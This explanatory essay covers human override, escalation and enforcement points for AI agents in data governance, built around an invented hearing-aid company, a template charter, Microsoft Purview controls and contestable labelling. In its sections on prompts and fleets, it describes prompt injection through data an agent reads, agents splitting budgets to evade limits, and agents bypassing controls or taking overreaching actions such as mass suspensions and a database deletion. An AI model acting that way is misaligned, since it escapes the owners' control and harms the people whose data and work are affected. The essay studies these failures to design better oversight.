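# Human override and escalation rights over AI agents in data governance

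## Data owners, trustees and the agents that act on their data

Data governance determines who may make decisions about an organisation's data and who is accountable for them. These decisions include which staff may open a table of customer records, what its columns mean and how long the organisation keeps the records. Until recently, people made these decisions and carried out most of them. Organisations now give part of the work to AI agents. These are systems built on a language model that pursue a task by calling tools, such as a database query or a delete command. Human override and escalation rights determine who can refuse, halt or undo an agent's action, and when an agent must pass a decision to a person.

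An invented company sells hearing aids and keeps its orders in one sales table, which forty analysts share to forecast demand. One night, the company's agent for finding sensitive data reads the table's free-text notes column and finds diagnoses and hearing-test results, which call-centre staff have been pasting in for months. Nobody had cleared the analysts to see health records, and the agent uses its permissions tool to suspend access for all forty. In the morning the analysts cannot work, and someone has to decide whether the suspension was right, what happens to the records and who regains access.

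### Who holds the decision

Who that someone is depends on how the company has assigned its decision rights. Khatri and Brown (2010) distinguish governance, which settles who makes decisions, from management, which involves making those decisions and carrying them out. For example, choosing who sets the standard for data quality is governance, while choosing the actual measure of quality is management. They sort decisions about data into five domains. The last column of the table, which is not from their paper, lists work that an organisation could give an agent in each domain.

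| Domain | What someone has to decide | Work for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Data principles | What the business uses data for, and when to share or reuse it | Draft a data-sharing policy |
| Data quality | How accurate, timely, complete and credible the data must be | Flag or correct faulty entries |
| Metadata | What the data means and how to describe it | Classify a column as health data |
| Data access | Who may use the data, and under what safeguards | Mask values; grant, suspend or revoke access |
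| Data lifecycle | How long to keep the data, and when to archive or destroy it | Archive or delete records |

Khatri and Brown expect different people to hold these rights. In their sample design, executives decide on principles, managers in the business units decide on quality, and a central specialist decides on access, with the units taking part but having no authority. At a large insurer they studied, a committee governed access. The hearing-aid agent moved from one kind of decision to another in a single night. It classified a column, which is a metadata decision, and then changed forty people's access based on its own classification.

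Most organisations spread the rights over three or four roles. The data owner is the person or body with authority to decide who may use a dataset and for what. The UK government's *Data Ownership in Government*, a 2023 model for departments, places owners at leadership level. They need not know the data in detail, but they are accountable for limiting access to authorised people and for having a retention schedule. A data steward maintains the dataset's definitions, quality and classification day to day on the owner's behalf. A custodian runs the systems that hold the data and implements the owner's access rules.

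At the hearing-aid company, the head of sales is the owner, someone in sales operations is the steward and a database engineer is the custodian. The engineer could restore forty accounts in a minute but has no authority to do so. An agent with a permissions tool is in much the same position, because it can change permissions but has no authority to do so without a delegation. The UNT System's *Information Ownership Guide* (2026), from a group of Texas universities, defines delegation as a specific written transfer of authority from owner to steward. It would be sensible to put an agent's delegation in writing too.

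*Data Stewardship Decoded* (Verhulst, 2025) describes four uses of "data stewardship": a set of skills, a role inside an organisation, an intermediary between organisations, and a set of principles. Even the role inside an organisation, in this account, mostly involves working with outside partners who might reuse the data. The steward relevant to overriding an agent is the one whose work is internal.

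"Trustee" has two quite different senses. At Stony Brook University, data trustees are leaders at vice-president level or above who have ultimate responsibility for designated data and delegate its care to stewards. Under Hong Kong Baptist University's *Data Governance Roles & Responsibilities*, such trustees approve classifications and access controls and review the cases that stewards escalate. A trustee can also be an independent party who decides about data for the benefit of others. The Open Data Institute's *A data trust provides independent, fiduciary stewardship of data* compares this arrangement to a land trust. The trustee owes the beneficiaries a fiduciary duty, which includes undivided loyalty. A vice-president serving as the hearing-aid company's trustee would answer to the company, whereas a fiduciary trustee acting for the patients would answer to them and might have to refuse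 something the company badly wants.

The word "owner" is usually misleading because it suggests property. The UK government's 2023 model describes ownership in terms of formal roles and accountability, and explicitly sets aside "possession of data". Copyright and database rights in government material belong to the Crown and are administered by the Keeper of Public Records, so a civil servant who "owns" a dataset holds neither. Similarly, the glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses *information owner* for an official with authority over specified information and its controls. Data about people gives another reason to use the word carefully, because data protection law puts duties on the organisation that decides why and how to process the data and gives rights to the people described.

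The meaning of data ownership varies between policies. The *Data Oversight Policy* of SUNY Plattsburgh, a State University of New York campus, defines the owner as an individual who, among other things, "holds the legal rights". Hong Kong Baptist University's *Data Governance Policy at a Glance* declares institutional data to be the property of the university itself and assigns the roles separately. An internal policy can divide authority among an institution's own staff, but it cannot settle whether the law recognises property in the data.

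In practice, human override requires a named person, because an agent that escalates to an unfilled role reaches no one. The UK government's *Data asset management policy in government* requires every data asset that a department identifies to have a named owner who answers for decisions about it. This may take a while to put into practice, as the government's *Data ownership model* (2026) still starts from a lack of shared understanding of who is responsible for what.

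### Advice and action

In the table, "classify" means to attach a label to data, such as "health", that other rules depend on. "Mask" means to replace sensitive values with blanks or codes so that people can still use the rest. "Quarantine" means to move a file or data table out of users' reach until someone has checked it.

It is hard to say how many organisations let agents do these things unsupervised. Garg (2026), in *Who Owns the Agent When It Acts on Your Data?*, writes that agents now read and update data and trigger further actions on their own, and points to a coding agent that deleted a production database in July 2025. Garg is a Deloitte consultant arguing a case in a trade magazine, and gives no count of firms whose agents can change access or delete data. More relevant to override is a Cloud Security Alliance survey that Garg cites, in which 68% of organisations could not reliably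 tell agent activity from human activity in their own systems. If the hearing-aid company were among them, its staff might lose time questioning the database engineer about a lockout the agent had caused.

How easily people can catch an agent's error depends largely on whether the agent advises or acts, and a verb like "label" can mean either. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) gives an example from building equipment. If an agent labels a mixed-air temperature sensor as a discharge-air sensor, a monitoring system could mistake normal mixing for a failed heating coil and send out a technician with the wrong diagnosis. The error spreads when someone copies the mapping to other units of the same model. A steward can catch the error if the agent only proposes the label, but if the agent writes directly to the catalogue, the technician may be the first to notice.

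Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, divide the path more finely, into prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. For the hearing-aid agent, "this column probably holds health data" is a prediction and "suspend the analysts" is a recommendation. Adopting the recommendation is the decision, and the tool call that changes the permissions is the execution. An organisation can choose which of these steps is the last an agent may take.

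Permission to read data therefore does not settle what an agent may do next. Darapaneni and colleagues divide an agent's authority into four parts: the data it may read, the inferences it may draw, the tools it may call and the actions it may take. In their example, a purchasing agent places a series of bad orders because a supplier's catalogue page contains an instruction to do so. The agent has a valid identity, clearance to read the data and permission to use the ordering tool, so a system that checks only access would not stop it. The hearing-aid agent was likewise allowed to read the notes column, but the company should have decided beforehand whether it was also allowed to suspend forty people.

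### Veto, stop, reversal, release

An override is a person's binding decision that replaces the agent's. It takes four forms, and which are available depends largely on when the person intervenes.

A veto blocks a proposed action before it takes effect. If the company had set its agent to propose suspensions and wait for an answer, the head of sales could have read the proposal, seen that masking the notes column would be enough, and refused the suspension without interrupting any analyst's work. But the health records would have stayed open to all forty analysts until she read her messages.

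A stop halts an action or an agent that is already running. Suppose that by half past eight the agent has moved on to the warranty table and begun suspending the repair staff's access, and the steward stops it. The repair staff it had not yet reached keep their access, but the forty analysts are still locked out, because a stop doesn't undo what the agent has already done.

Undoing that requires a reversal, which restores the earlier state after an action has taken effect. The head of sales has the engineer mask the notes column and then restore the permissions the analysts had the day before.

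A release permits something that an automated control has blocked. Suppose that during the suspension, one analyst urgently needs the table to trace every buyer of a model whose battery overheats. The head of sales gives that analyst access for that purpose. The suspension still applies to the other thirty-nine analysts, which is how a release differs from a reversal.

Escalation passes a decision to someone else. The agent can pass the case to the steward, who has no power to clear anyone for health data and so passes it to the head of sales. She may pass part of it to a trustee, such as whether the company should tell the patients. Every such chain needs rules on what triggers it and what happens if nobody answers in time, and these rules differ a good deal between systems.

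The agent's suspension at ten past two was an interim measure, a reversible protective step that lasts until a person decides. Final enforcement is the decision that settles a breach or dispute and fixes its consequence. Suppose the access logs show that one of the forty copied several hundred patients' notes and sent them to a friend at a marketing firm. After hearing the analyst's account, the company permanently ends that person's access and orders the deletion of the pasted notes. The analyst's entry in the permissions system may look the same as it did on the night of the suspension, but it is now based on a finding about one person's conduct rather than a suspicion about a table. The suspension also cut off thirty-nine people who had done nothing wrong.

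If nobody reviews a suspension, it can become a permanent exclusion that no one decided on. An expiry date or a named reviewer guards against this.

### What can be undone

The argument for letting an agent suspend access at night without asking is that the suspension is reversible. Someone can restore the account's access if the system kept a record of the old permissions. Disclosing a record is not reversible, because the company can demand that the marketing firm delete the patients' notes but cannot check every copy or make anyone forget what they read. Masking is reversible if the original values are stored somewhere, and deletion is reversible only if there is a usable backup.

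Some effects of an agent's action remain after the earlier state is restored. If forty analysts are locked out for two hours, they lose eighty hours of work in total. The sensor label in Akhtar and Freeman's example takes seconds to correct, but by then the technician has already made the trip.

In the hearing-aid case, the agent's suspension was easy to undo, but a person who overrides it risks a disclosure that nobody can take back. This gives some reason to let the agent suspend access on its own authority while requiring a person to decide on a release or a deletion. The reasoning depends on what the data is for. If the table had been a hospital's list of current medication, a two-hour suspension could itself do harm that restoring access would not repair.

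### Why a prompt is not an enforcement point

Suppose the company now decides that the agent may suspend at most ten accounts per task without the owner's approval. It could write that sentence into the agent's prompt, the text the model receives before it starts work. Or it could build the limit into a software component between the agent and the permissions system, which refuses the eleventh suspension. The component is an enforcement point: it carries out or refuses actions according to policy, and it sits outside the agent's control. (The name is a little unfortunate. The component applies a rule that people have already made, and final enforcement remains a separate decision.)

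Darapaneni and colleagues adapt the idea from zero-trust security, which checks every request wherever it comes from. In their design, each proposed tool call goes first to the enforcement point. A policy engine then checks who delegated the task, where the instruction came from, what the action is worth, whether anyone can reverse it and whether it sends data outside the organisation. The engine allows the call, denies it or refers it to a person for review, and the system logs the decision. The check on outgoing data matters because an agent's emails and uploads travel through authorised channels, which leak detection at the network's edge does not inspect.

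An instruction in a prompt does none of this. The model receives both its instructions and the data it reads as text, and works out its next step from all of it. A line in the notes column reading "restore access for all accounts" may therefore influence the agent as if the company had written it. This is called prompt injection, and Darapaneni and colleagues judge that the known defences reduce it without eliminating it. Even without an attacker, an agent may follow the ten-account rule on most nights and break it on one, because a model's output is probabilistic. The enforcement point refuses the eleventh suspension whatever the model has read, as long as the agent has no other way into the database. An agent that also holds the database administrator's password can bypass the limit.

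Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the design. The policy engine relies on the agent's software to label the source of each instruction correctly, and a compromised agent might mislabel it. The engine also evaluates one action at a time, so a series of permitted actions can add up to a harmful one. An agent limited to ten suspensions per task could still lock out all forty analysts in four tasks.

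## Which actions go to a person: a model charter and Microsoft's data-loss controls

The hearing-aid company's limit of ten suspensions per task is an escalation rule for one kind of action. The agent handles the first ten alone, and a person decides on the eleventh. A company with many agents needs a rule like this for every kind of action and someone with the authority to set the limits.

Darapaneni and colleagues' book includes a template charter for deciding which agent actions go to a person, with twelve clauses and brackets for the organisation to fill in. Under the charter, a governance council with one outside member decides how much each kind of agent may do alone, the value above which a person must review an action, which irreversible actions always need review, and which conditions halt a group of agents. An AI governance officer, who reports to the chief executive, keeps these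 rules in a form that software can apply.

### Allow, review or deny

In the book's sample code, the enforcement point can deny a tool call, allow it, or send it to a person. It denies the call unless the agent has a valid identity and delegation, a right to use that tool for that class of action, and enough left in its budget of steps and money. Any data the agent sends out must also go to a listed destination. The code then allows the action only if it is reversible, its value is under the limit for its class, and the instruction came from the person who delegated the task or from the system prompt (the organisation's standing instructions to the agent). Most actions that pass the first checks but fail one of these later ones go to a person.

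Darapaneni and colleagues tried the policy on seven classes of action at six values each. With a trusted instruction, reads and drafts run unattended at any value and updates run unattended below their limit, while every order, payment and deletion goes to review. If the instruction came from something the agent read, such as an email attachment, even a read needs review, and the policy denies anything irreversible. (The book counts seven unattended combinations out of 84. That can't be right, because trusted reads and drafts alone make twelve.)

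The limits in the sample are in rupees, which suits purchasing better than data, since access to one patient's hearing test has no obvious price. A company using the template for data would probably have to count accounts or patients instead, and set a lower limit for health records than for order histories.

For the question of how much to review, Darapaneni and colleagues give a formula. If *a* is the share of actions that run without review, the expected cost per action is

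T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

*c* is the cost of one review, *h* is the expected harm from an unreviewed action when few go unreviewed, and β measures how quickly that harm grows as more of them do. The total cost is lowest when the share of actions that go unreviewed is a = (c − h) / 2βh, if that falls between 0 and 1. If a review takes €4 of a steward's time, *h* is €1 and β is 3, the company should let half the actions through without review. If *h* rises to €2, the share drops to one in six, and at €4 a person should review everything. Nobody has measured *h* or β in a real deployment, as Darapaneni and colleagues acknowledge, so the formula is more useful for showing how the best share changes than for setting a limit. The law may also require review of some decisions whatever the cost.

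### No agent holds a right its delegator lacks

Agents increasingly hand work to other agents, and their authority can grow with each handoff. In the book's running example, an Indian revenue official delegates citizens' complaints to a chain of agents. An attachment to one complaint contains an instruction to refund 5,000 rupees. The revenue department's agent includes the instruction in its summary and asks the next agent in the chain to pay.

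Under the charter, no agent may hold a right its delegator lacks. At the handoff, software compares the rights the department's agent tries to pass on with the rights it has. The department's agent has no right to make payments, so the next agent receives only the right to update the complaint's status. The system does not need to detect the attack, because no agent below the official in the chain ever has the power to pay.

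Darapaneni and colleagues estimate the rule's effect by assuming an 8% chance at each handoff that the request exceeds the delegator's authority. With no checks, the chance that a chain of eight handoffs ends in an unauthorised action is 1 − 0.92⁸, or about 49%. If a check at each handoff catches 95% of the excess requests, the chance falls to about 3%. An enforcement point that refuses 90% of the remaining excess requests lowers it to about 0.3%. These rates are assumptions, and the calculation treats the handoffs as independent, which they are not if one attacker controls what the whole chain reads. The rule also does not prevent errors by an agent that misunderstands its task but stays within its authority.

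The same rule determines where the hearing-aid company sends an escalation. An agent working for the steward can't clear anyone to see health data, because the steward can't, so its request has to go straight to the head of sales.

### Halting a group of agents

Darapaneni and colleagues apply limits to the total across a group of agents, which they call a fleet, to stop agents from getting around a limit by spreading an action over several tasks. In their example, two purchasing agents learn to split a budget so that neither reaches its limit. The hearing-aid company could halt all its access agents if together they suspend more than ten accounts in an hour.

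A circuit breaker is a control that halts agents automatically. It might trip when a budget runs out, agents make a burst of out-of-scope requests, tools return too many errors, or behaviour looks unusual. The council sets the conditions and decides who may halt the fleet by hand. Engineers trip and reset the breakers, and the halted agents keep their state so staff can find out what happened.

Every breaker trip also counts as a Tier 3 escalation, as does any action that bypasses the enforcement point, any irreversible action that ran without review, and any grant of more autonomy than the council allowed. The council holds an extraordinary session for each Tier 3 escalation. Most of these events are signs that a control has already failed, unlike an analyst's request for access, which needs an answer within a few hours.

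The template names no tier below the third, and it would be hard to run without one. Darapaneni and colleagues illustrate their targets with an invented fleet that takes 120,000 actions a quarter, 99% of which eventually pass through an enforcement point. The remaining 1,200 come to about thirteen a day. If each counts as a bypass, the council would have to meet about thirteen times a day. An organisation adopting the charter would need a lower tier in which the officer handles isolated cases and takes only serious or repeated ones to the council.

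### Prohibition, irreversibility, value and uncertainty

Organisations can identify the actions that need a person in several ways. The simplest is a prohibition, though prohibited actions usually shouldn't go to a person. If nobody may send diagnoses to a marketing firm, the enforcement point can block the transfer, and asking someone each time would only create chances to approve it. A person is needed when somebody claims an exception, and that claim should go to whoever has the authority to change the rule.

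A rule that sends irreversible actions to a person catches small actions that matter a lot to someone, such as deleting the only copy of a patient's hearing test. Applying it requires judging effects outside the database as well as within it, because a recalled email may already have been read, as Darapaneni and colleagues point out. The rule also sends people a good deal of trivial work, since deleting an old test file is irreversible too. The council can exempt such files, but it has to anticipate them.

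A value threshold is easy for software to check, and it keeps small routine actions out of the human review queue. But agents can split a large action into small ones that fall below the threshold. Size is also a poor guide to sensitivity, since ten thousand postcodes may be less sensitive than one diagnosis.

The agent's uncertainty looks like the most efficient trigger of all, because it promises to send people only the hard cases.

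However, confidence in a label is a poor guide to whether the action based on it is wise, so it would have been the wrong measure on the night of the suspension. The hearing-aid agent no doubt had high confidence that the notes column held health data, and it was right. The questionable step was locking out forty people when masking one column would have been enough.

An agent's confidence also doesn't fall when the agent lacks information it has no reason to expect, such as a product recall planned for the next morning. Text that tricks an agent into restoring access can also trick it into reporting 99% confidence. Even when its confidence is accurate, an agent that is right 99% of the time will mislabel 200 of 20,000 columns, and it may be equally sure of every label.

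Uncertainty is still a useful reason to add a review. *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI* (2026) describes a system with four levels of oversight (auto, spot check, gate and hold). The surrounding software computes the confidence floors, and it can raise a case above its default level but never lower it. If a company set the default for deletions at "gate", an agent's high confidence could not lower a deletion to "auto".

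*A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) similarly separates hard controls, which always block or escalate, from soft controls, which produce a risk signal for a language model to weigh in context. The soft controls include a review of files that an agent writes outside approved folders. Leaving that judgement to a model seems reasonable, provided someone can remove the file afterwards.

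### What an escalation rule has to settle

A trigger is only the start of an escalation rule. The hearing-aid company's full rule for access to the notes column might look like this:

| Element | The company's rule |
|---|---|
| Trigger | Someone asks to read the notes column |
| Recipient | The head of sales, as data owner |
| Evidence | Who is asking and why, how many patients the notes cover, and what the requester could do with a masked table |
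| Deadline | Two hours if someone's safety is at stake, otherwise two working days |
| No answer | The notes stay closed, the requester gets the masked table, and the request moves to the operations director |
| Absence or conflict of interest | The operations director decides from the start |

The evidence should give the recipient enough information to disagree with the agent. Darapaneni and colleagues want the record of each proposed action to include the source of the instruction, the documents the agent retrieved, the permission it would use, the value, the reversibility and the reasons. They warn that a reviewer may take the blame for everyone else in the chain unless the record shows what she could see. The company's rule adds the masked table because a reviewer who sees only "approve" and "reject" may not think of a milder option.

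Deadlines for human review have to allow for the time requests spend in the queue. In the invented fleet of 120,000 actions a quarter, people review about 4,100, and the wait falls from 50 hours to nine as the records improve. Nine hours is still far too long for a safety recall, so urgent requests need their own route. The sample code accepts only agent credentials that last fifteen minutes or less, so an agent that has waited nine hours for approval needs a new credential, and the enforcement point has to check the action again. The second check is probably a good thing, since the analyst may have changed jobs in the meantime.

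If nobody answers, the worst default is for the action to go ahead, because anyone who wants a bad request to succeed can send it at night or when the owner is busy. Refusal is a sensible default for disclosures and deletions, but it doesn't settle what should happen to a protective measure already in place, such as the suspension of the forty analysts. Letting the suspension lapse without review opens the health records again, but continuing it keeps the analysts from their work. The company can avoid both by having the owner approve a fallback in advance. After the deadline, the system then masks the notes, restores the rest of the table and sends the case to the next person.

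That next person must be able to decide. A deputy who reports to the head of sales is fine when the head is on holiday, but a poor choice when the head has a conflict of interest. If the head of sales told call-centre staff to paste diagnoses into the notes, neither she nor anyone whose pay she sets should decide whether the practice broke the rules.

Some actions, such as permanently deleting patient records or sending them outside the company, may warrant dual approval, meaning that two people must agree first. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend approval by more than one person for changes to the policy itself, because whoever controls the policy controls what every agent may do. Requiring a second approval can cause delays. If two approvers each respond in time 90% of the time, independently of each other, both do so only 81% of the time. The second approval also adds little protection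 if that person approves because the first one did.

### Block, override and report in Microsoft Purview

Microsoft Purview is a commercial suite of data governance tools, and many of its controls over people raise the same design questions. Its data loss prevention (DLP) software scans emails, files and chat messages for sensitive content and intervenes when someone is about to send that content somewhere it shouldn't go. Microsoft's *Data Loss Prevention policy reference*, whose text appears to date from 2024, lists three responses to an activity on a work device, such as copying a file to a USB stick. Purview can record it, block it, or block it with an override.

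An override lets the person whose action Purview blocked go ahead with it. Purview logs the justification, which can include standard reasons: the match is a false positive, the recipient is entitled to the data, or a manager has approved. The user can add up to 500 characters of explanation. "Manager approved" is the user's claim, and Microsoft describes no step for confirming it with the manager. An AI agent operating someone's mailbox could presumably choose the same reason.

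Purview has a separate approval step for email. It can forward a message to the sender's manager or other named approvers and hold it until they decide. If the manager approves, Purview still applies the remaining rules, and one of them may block the message. But if the strictest rule the message matched allows an override, a sender who uses it also overrides every other rule the message matched. A sender's own justification can therefore release a message that a manager's approval would not. An organisation can prevent this for health data by adding a rule that blocks it without allowing an override, because Purview applies the strictest matching rule.

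Microsoft offers overrides so that people can get on with their work and so that their justifications can help administrators correct a new policy. *Manage and respond to data loss prevention policy violations* gives the example of a rule for tax identification numbers that keeps catching a company's product numbers, which look similar. Users report the false positives, and an administrator changes the rule to exclude product numbers. According to ADMIN Magazine, an organisation can also let employees override a policy by reporting a false positive, so that the report immediately lifts the block.

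There is a fair case for trusting the sender, who often has information that a pattern-matching rule lacks, such as that the recipient is the patient's own doctor. If most matches are false, sending all of them to a manager would make the real ones harder to spot. But checks made after an email is sent are limited. At Bowdoin College in the United States, IT Security reviews the logged overrides (*Override a block when Microsoft 365 flags sensitive information*). This may discourage careless overrides, but it can't retrieve an email that has already been sent.

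Purview also has an AI agent, which Microsoft's *Data Security Triage Agent in Data Loss Prevention* (2025) lists as generally available from December 2025. The agent sorts alerts from DLP rules into "needs attention", "less urgent" and "not categorized", with a summary for the human analyst. Microsoft gives it roles that let it view and download the content behind an alert. Administrators can also turn on a preview feature in which the agent sends a daily message asking the last person who edited a file to remove the sensitive information.

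Most of this is advice, but it affects what people look at. Staff can give the agent instructions in plain language, and one of Microsoft's examples tells it to lower the priority of alerts about PDF and JPG files. If the hearing-aid company did that, an alert about a scanned audiogram being sent outside the company might be marked "less urgent". If analysts never reached those alerts, the result would be much the same as if someone had approved the disclosure. Someone who can accept that risk should therefore approve any instruction that lowers priorities.

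### Why a release needs more authority than a stop

It makes sense to let almost anyone on the staff stop an agent, but to reserve data releases for the data owner or someone the owner has authorised. Stopping an agent usually requires very little knowledge. If an agent is deleting tables and an engineer doesn't understand why, halting it causes a delay, and the agent can start again later. Releasing data requires knowing what it contains, who will receive it and whether they may have it, and an error can be permanent. Requiring two signatures for a stop would be a mistake, because the damage would continue until the second person signed.

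Stopping an agent can leave data less protected if the agent's job was to protect it. When the steward halted the hearing-aid agent partway through the warranty table, the repair staff it hadn't reached kept their access to the table, including any health notes in it. Deactivating Purview's triage agent can also weaken protection, because alerts then go back to an unsorted queue. A practical rule is to let anyone stop an agent that changes or sends data, but to tell the data owner at once if the agent was protecting something.

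Restarting an agent is a kind of release, because it permits actions that the stop had prevented. The charter leaves resetting breakers to engineers, who can judge whether the software works but not whether the company should accept the risk again. The council is notified of every trip, but the template does not require engineers to wait for the council before restarting the agent. If the agent can delete records, the owner should probably have to agree before it is restarted.

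Releases with wider effects should also require more authority. An override in Purview usually affects one message, whereas excluding product numbers from the tax rule affects every later message, including any with a real tax number that looks like a product number. The exclusion may well be right, but the people responsible for the policy should make that decision, and it is an obvious candidate for dual approval.

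### One request under both designs

Suppose the forty analysts are still locked out when the company learns that the battery in one of its hearing aid models overheats. At 9:15 an analyst asks for the sales table, including the notes, because some customers told the call centre that their hearing aids had become hot. The head of sales is on a flight until three.

Under the charter's design, the analyst files a ticket and an access agent prepares the grant. The company has chosen to treat the head of sales's standing order to prepare access requests as the agent's instruction, so the ticket is only information and the request goes to review. If the ticket were the instruction, the policy would deny the request outright, because the instruction would come from something the agent read and a disclosure is irreversible.

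The head of sales receives the request with the agent's reasons. She could also receive an assessment like the one in *Data Product MCP* (2026), where a language model compares the stated purpose of an access request with the dataset's contract and the organisation's policies. The model writes warnings for the owner, who approves or rejects the request. In this case, the model might write that tracing buyers doesn't require their diagnoses.

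She doesn't answer by the 11:15 deadline. The template has no rule for a missed deadline, so under the template alone the request would wait. The company's own rule gives the analyst the masked table and sends the request to the operations director. The analyst uses the table to start calling every buyer of the faulty model. The director approves access to notes that mention heat or batteries, for this analyst only, until midnight. The agent gets a new credential, the enforcement point checks the grant again, and by noon the analyst is calling the customers who reported a hot device.

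In Purview, the analyst instead asks the steward, who can still open the table, to email her an export. His message matches a rule for health data. If the rule allows an override, he selects "recipient entitled", types "battery recall" and sends the file within a minute. The recall starts early, but the analyst now has every patient's diagnosis and hearing-test results in her inbox, and the head of sales may learn of the override only from the log.

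If the rule requires a manager's approval, the message goes to the head of sales and waits. Microsoft's policy reference gives no time limit or fallback, so the message is still waiting at 11:15. The company could have named the operations director as an approver, but only individually, because Purview doesn't accept groups as approvers. The steward could also delete the notes column and send the file again, which would give the analyst the list of buyers without the diagnoses. If the steward doesn't think of this, the file waits until the head of sales lands at three.

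## A steward contests an agent's metadata before it is saved

The hearing-aid company restricts the notes column because an agent labelled it as health data. If the agent had labelled it "delivery notes", the analyst tracing the batteries could have read every patient's diagnosis without asking for permission.

A wrong label also spreads, because other systems copy it. The company might pass its column labels to a reporting tool and a marketing database, which each use them to set their own access rules. In Akhtar and Freeman's building example, a mistaken sensor label passes to other units of the same model. Few people can catch such a mistake. Control and fault-detection software depends on building metadata, but interpreting that metadata still takes experts who know the particular building, as Ko, Jung and colleagues (2026) point out in *BrickQA*.

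Akhtar and Freeman propose that a steward examine each label before the system saves it. The steward can dispute both the label and the reasons for it.

### Contesting a reason

A decision is contestable if someone can challenge it and the system can change it when the challenge succeeds. *Contestable AI needs Computational Argumentation* (Leofante, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that this requires an explanation from the system, grounds from the challenger, a way for the two to interact, and a way to correct the error. Its example is a loan system that requires continuous employment and treats any career break as an interruption. A refused applicant can contest the refusal or the step that counted her parental leave against her, and a regulator can contest the rule itself.

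A steward who can only approve or reject a label can contest the result but not the step that led to it. Akhtar and Freeman's design gives her access to the steps, in four phases:

1. **Data analysis.** The system collects the relevant records, fixes their versions and retrieves similar past decisions.
2. **Argumentation.** Specialist agents submit arguments for and against each candidate label, with a cited source and a base score for each argument.
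3. **Contestation.** The steward can accept an argument, reject it, modify it or add one of her own.
4. **Selection and storage.** Software scores the remaining arguments and selects a label. If the steward authorises it, the system saves the label together with the arguments.

### Scoring a warranty claim

Akhtar and Freeman work through an invented warranty claim for an air handler, the unit that conditions and circulates a building's air. The claim has a fault code for supply-air temperature, and a technician has replaced the temperature sensor. But the technician's note reports that the fault remained and that the linkage on a damper, a flap that controls airflow, was loose. The agents have to tag the claim as either sensor drift ("Sensor") or damper linkage failure ("Linkage"). They submit eight arguments:

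| Argument | Effect | Basis | Base score |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | For Sensor | The claim has a supply-air temperature fault code | 0.70 |
| S2 | For Sensor | The technician replaced the sensor | 0.65 |
| S3 | For Sensor | A service bulletin's title mentions sensor drift | 0.80 |
| S4 | Against Sensor | The damper received new commands but did not move | 0.75 |
| S5 | Against Sensor | The bulletin covers a different range of serial numbers | 0.75 |
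| D1 | For Linkage | The damper received new commands but did not move | 0.80 |
| D2 | For Linkage | The technician saw a loose linkage | 0.85 |
| D3 | Against Linkage | The fault code points to a sensor | 0.70 |

The arguments form a graph, in which each link marks one argument as supporting or attacking another. Arguments on the same side of a candidate support each other, and arguments on opposite sides attack each other. Every argument starts with a strength equal to its base score, and the software then updates all the strengths at once:

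new strength = sig(τ + α(S − A))

τ is the argument's base score, *S* is the total current strength of its supporters and *A* is the total for its attackers. α sets how much the other arguments count, and here it is 0.3. The function sig(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) keeps every strength between 0 and 1.

S1 has a base score of 0.70. Its supporters, S2 and S3, start at 0.65 and 0.80, and its attackers, S4 and S5, both start at 0.75. The first update is therefore

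sig(0.70 + 0.3(1.45 − 1.50)) = sig(0.685) = 0.665

After ten updates, the strengths are 0.683 for S1, 0.673 for S2, 0.703 for S3, and 0.576 each for S4 and S5. A candidate's margin is the total strength of the arguments for it minus the total strength of those against it. Sensor's margin is 0.907 and Linkage's is 0.839, so the software would select sensor drift.

Another agent, the reconciler, flags that S3 and S5 conflict, but it has no power to choose between the tags. The steward checks the bulletin and rejects S3 because the bulletin covers serial numbers ending in 1000 to 1999, and this unit's ends in 2407. She also adds S6, an argument against Sensor with a base score of 0.85, because replacing the sensor did not clear the fault. After the software rescores the arguments, S1 falls to 0.557 and Sensor's margin to −1.016. Linkage stays at 0.839, now well ahead.

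Either edit alone would have been enough. The formula gives Sensor a margin of about −0.04 if S3 is rejected and nothing is added, and about −0.07 if S6 is added and S3 is kept.

### How far to trust the margins

Akhtar and Freeman chose the base scores themselves to produce a contested decision. They claim only that the margins respond to a steward's edits, and have not measured whether their method picks the right tag more often than another method would.

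The formula gives an argument with a base score of zero and no other arguments linked to it a strength of 0.5, because sig(0) is 0.5. Under the standard rules described in *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (Yin, Potyka and colleagues, 2025), it would keep its score of zero. For the steward, marking an argument down is therefore quite different from rejecting it. If she had set S3's base score to zero, Sensor would have kept a margin of about 0.65. An agent could also raise a label's margin by submitting many weak arguments for it.

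Counting the same evidence twice has a similar effect. Akhtar and Freeman point out that S1 and S2 come from the same claim record. If S1 and S2 had counted as one argument with a base score of 0.70, Sensor's margin would have been almost exactly zero and Linkage would have led before the steward did anything.

The strengths could also in principle never settle, because the arguments support and attack each other in loops. Yin and colleagues cite graphs with loops where this happens under other scoring rules. With α at 0.3, the strengths are certain to settle if no argument has more than thirteen others linked to it, so they will settle in the warranty example. Akhtar and Freeman would replace the fixed ten updates with a rule that stops at a stated level of precision.

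### The one label that has been run

The warranty system is only a proposal, but Akhtar and Freeman have working code for part of the method. Their reference implementation uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to label data points from heating and cooling equipment at an invented site. The site has 247 points, and the code runs the full workflow on one of them, a temperature sensor named AHU-1-DISCH-T.

One agent sees only the sensor's name and takes "DISCH" to mean discharge air, the conditioned air leaving the unit. Another agent reads the manual, which places the sensor where outdoor and returning air mix, and explains that "DISCH" refers to the discharge side of the mixing box. Discharge air leads by almost nothing, since its margin is 0.045 and mixed air's is 0.044. Only the abbreviation supports the first agent's challenge to mixed air, so the reviewer rejects that challenge, and mixed air's margin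 rises to 0.821. Adding an argument that cites the manual raises it to 1.758.

Akhtar and Freeman warn that the display could mislead a reviewer here. After normalisation, the near tie appears as 1.00 and 0.99, which look like two nearly certain answers. They would also show the raw margins. The list of candidates also includes "supply air", which the Brick Schema, a standard vocabulary for building data, treats as another name for discharge air. The software scores the two names as competing answers when it should have merged them first.

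In this implementation the model assigns the base scores, which can vary between runs. A steward may therefore see a clear winner in one run and a near tie in the next, from the same manual and sensor.

### What authority the steward has

In the warranty example, the steward edits the arguments, the scoring engine selects Linkage, and she authorises the commit that saves the tag. Formally, she can only veto the outcome. But a single edit changed the winner, so in practice she has a good deal of control over what the engine selects.

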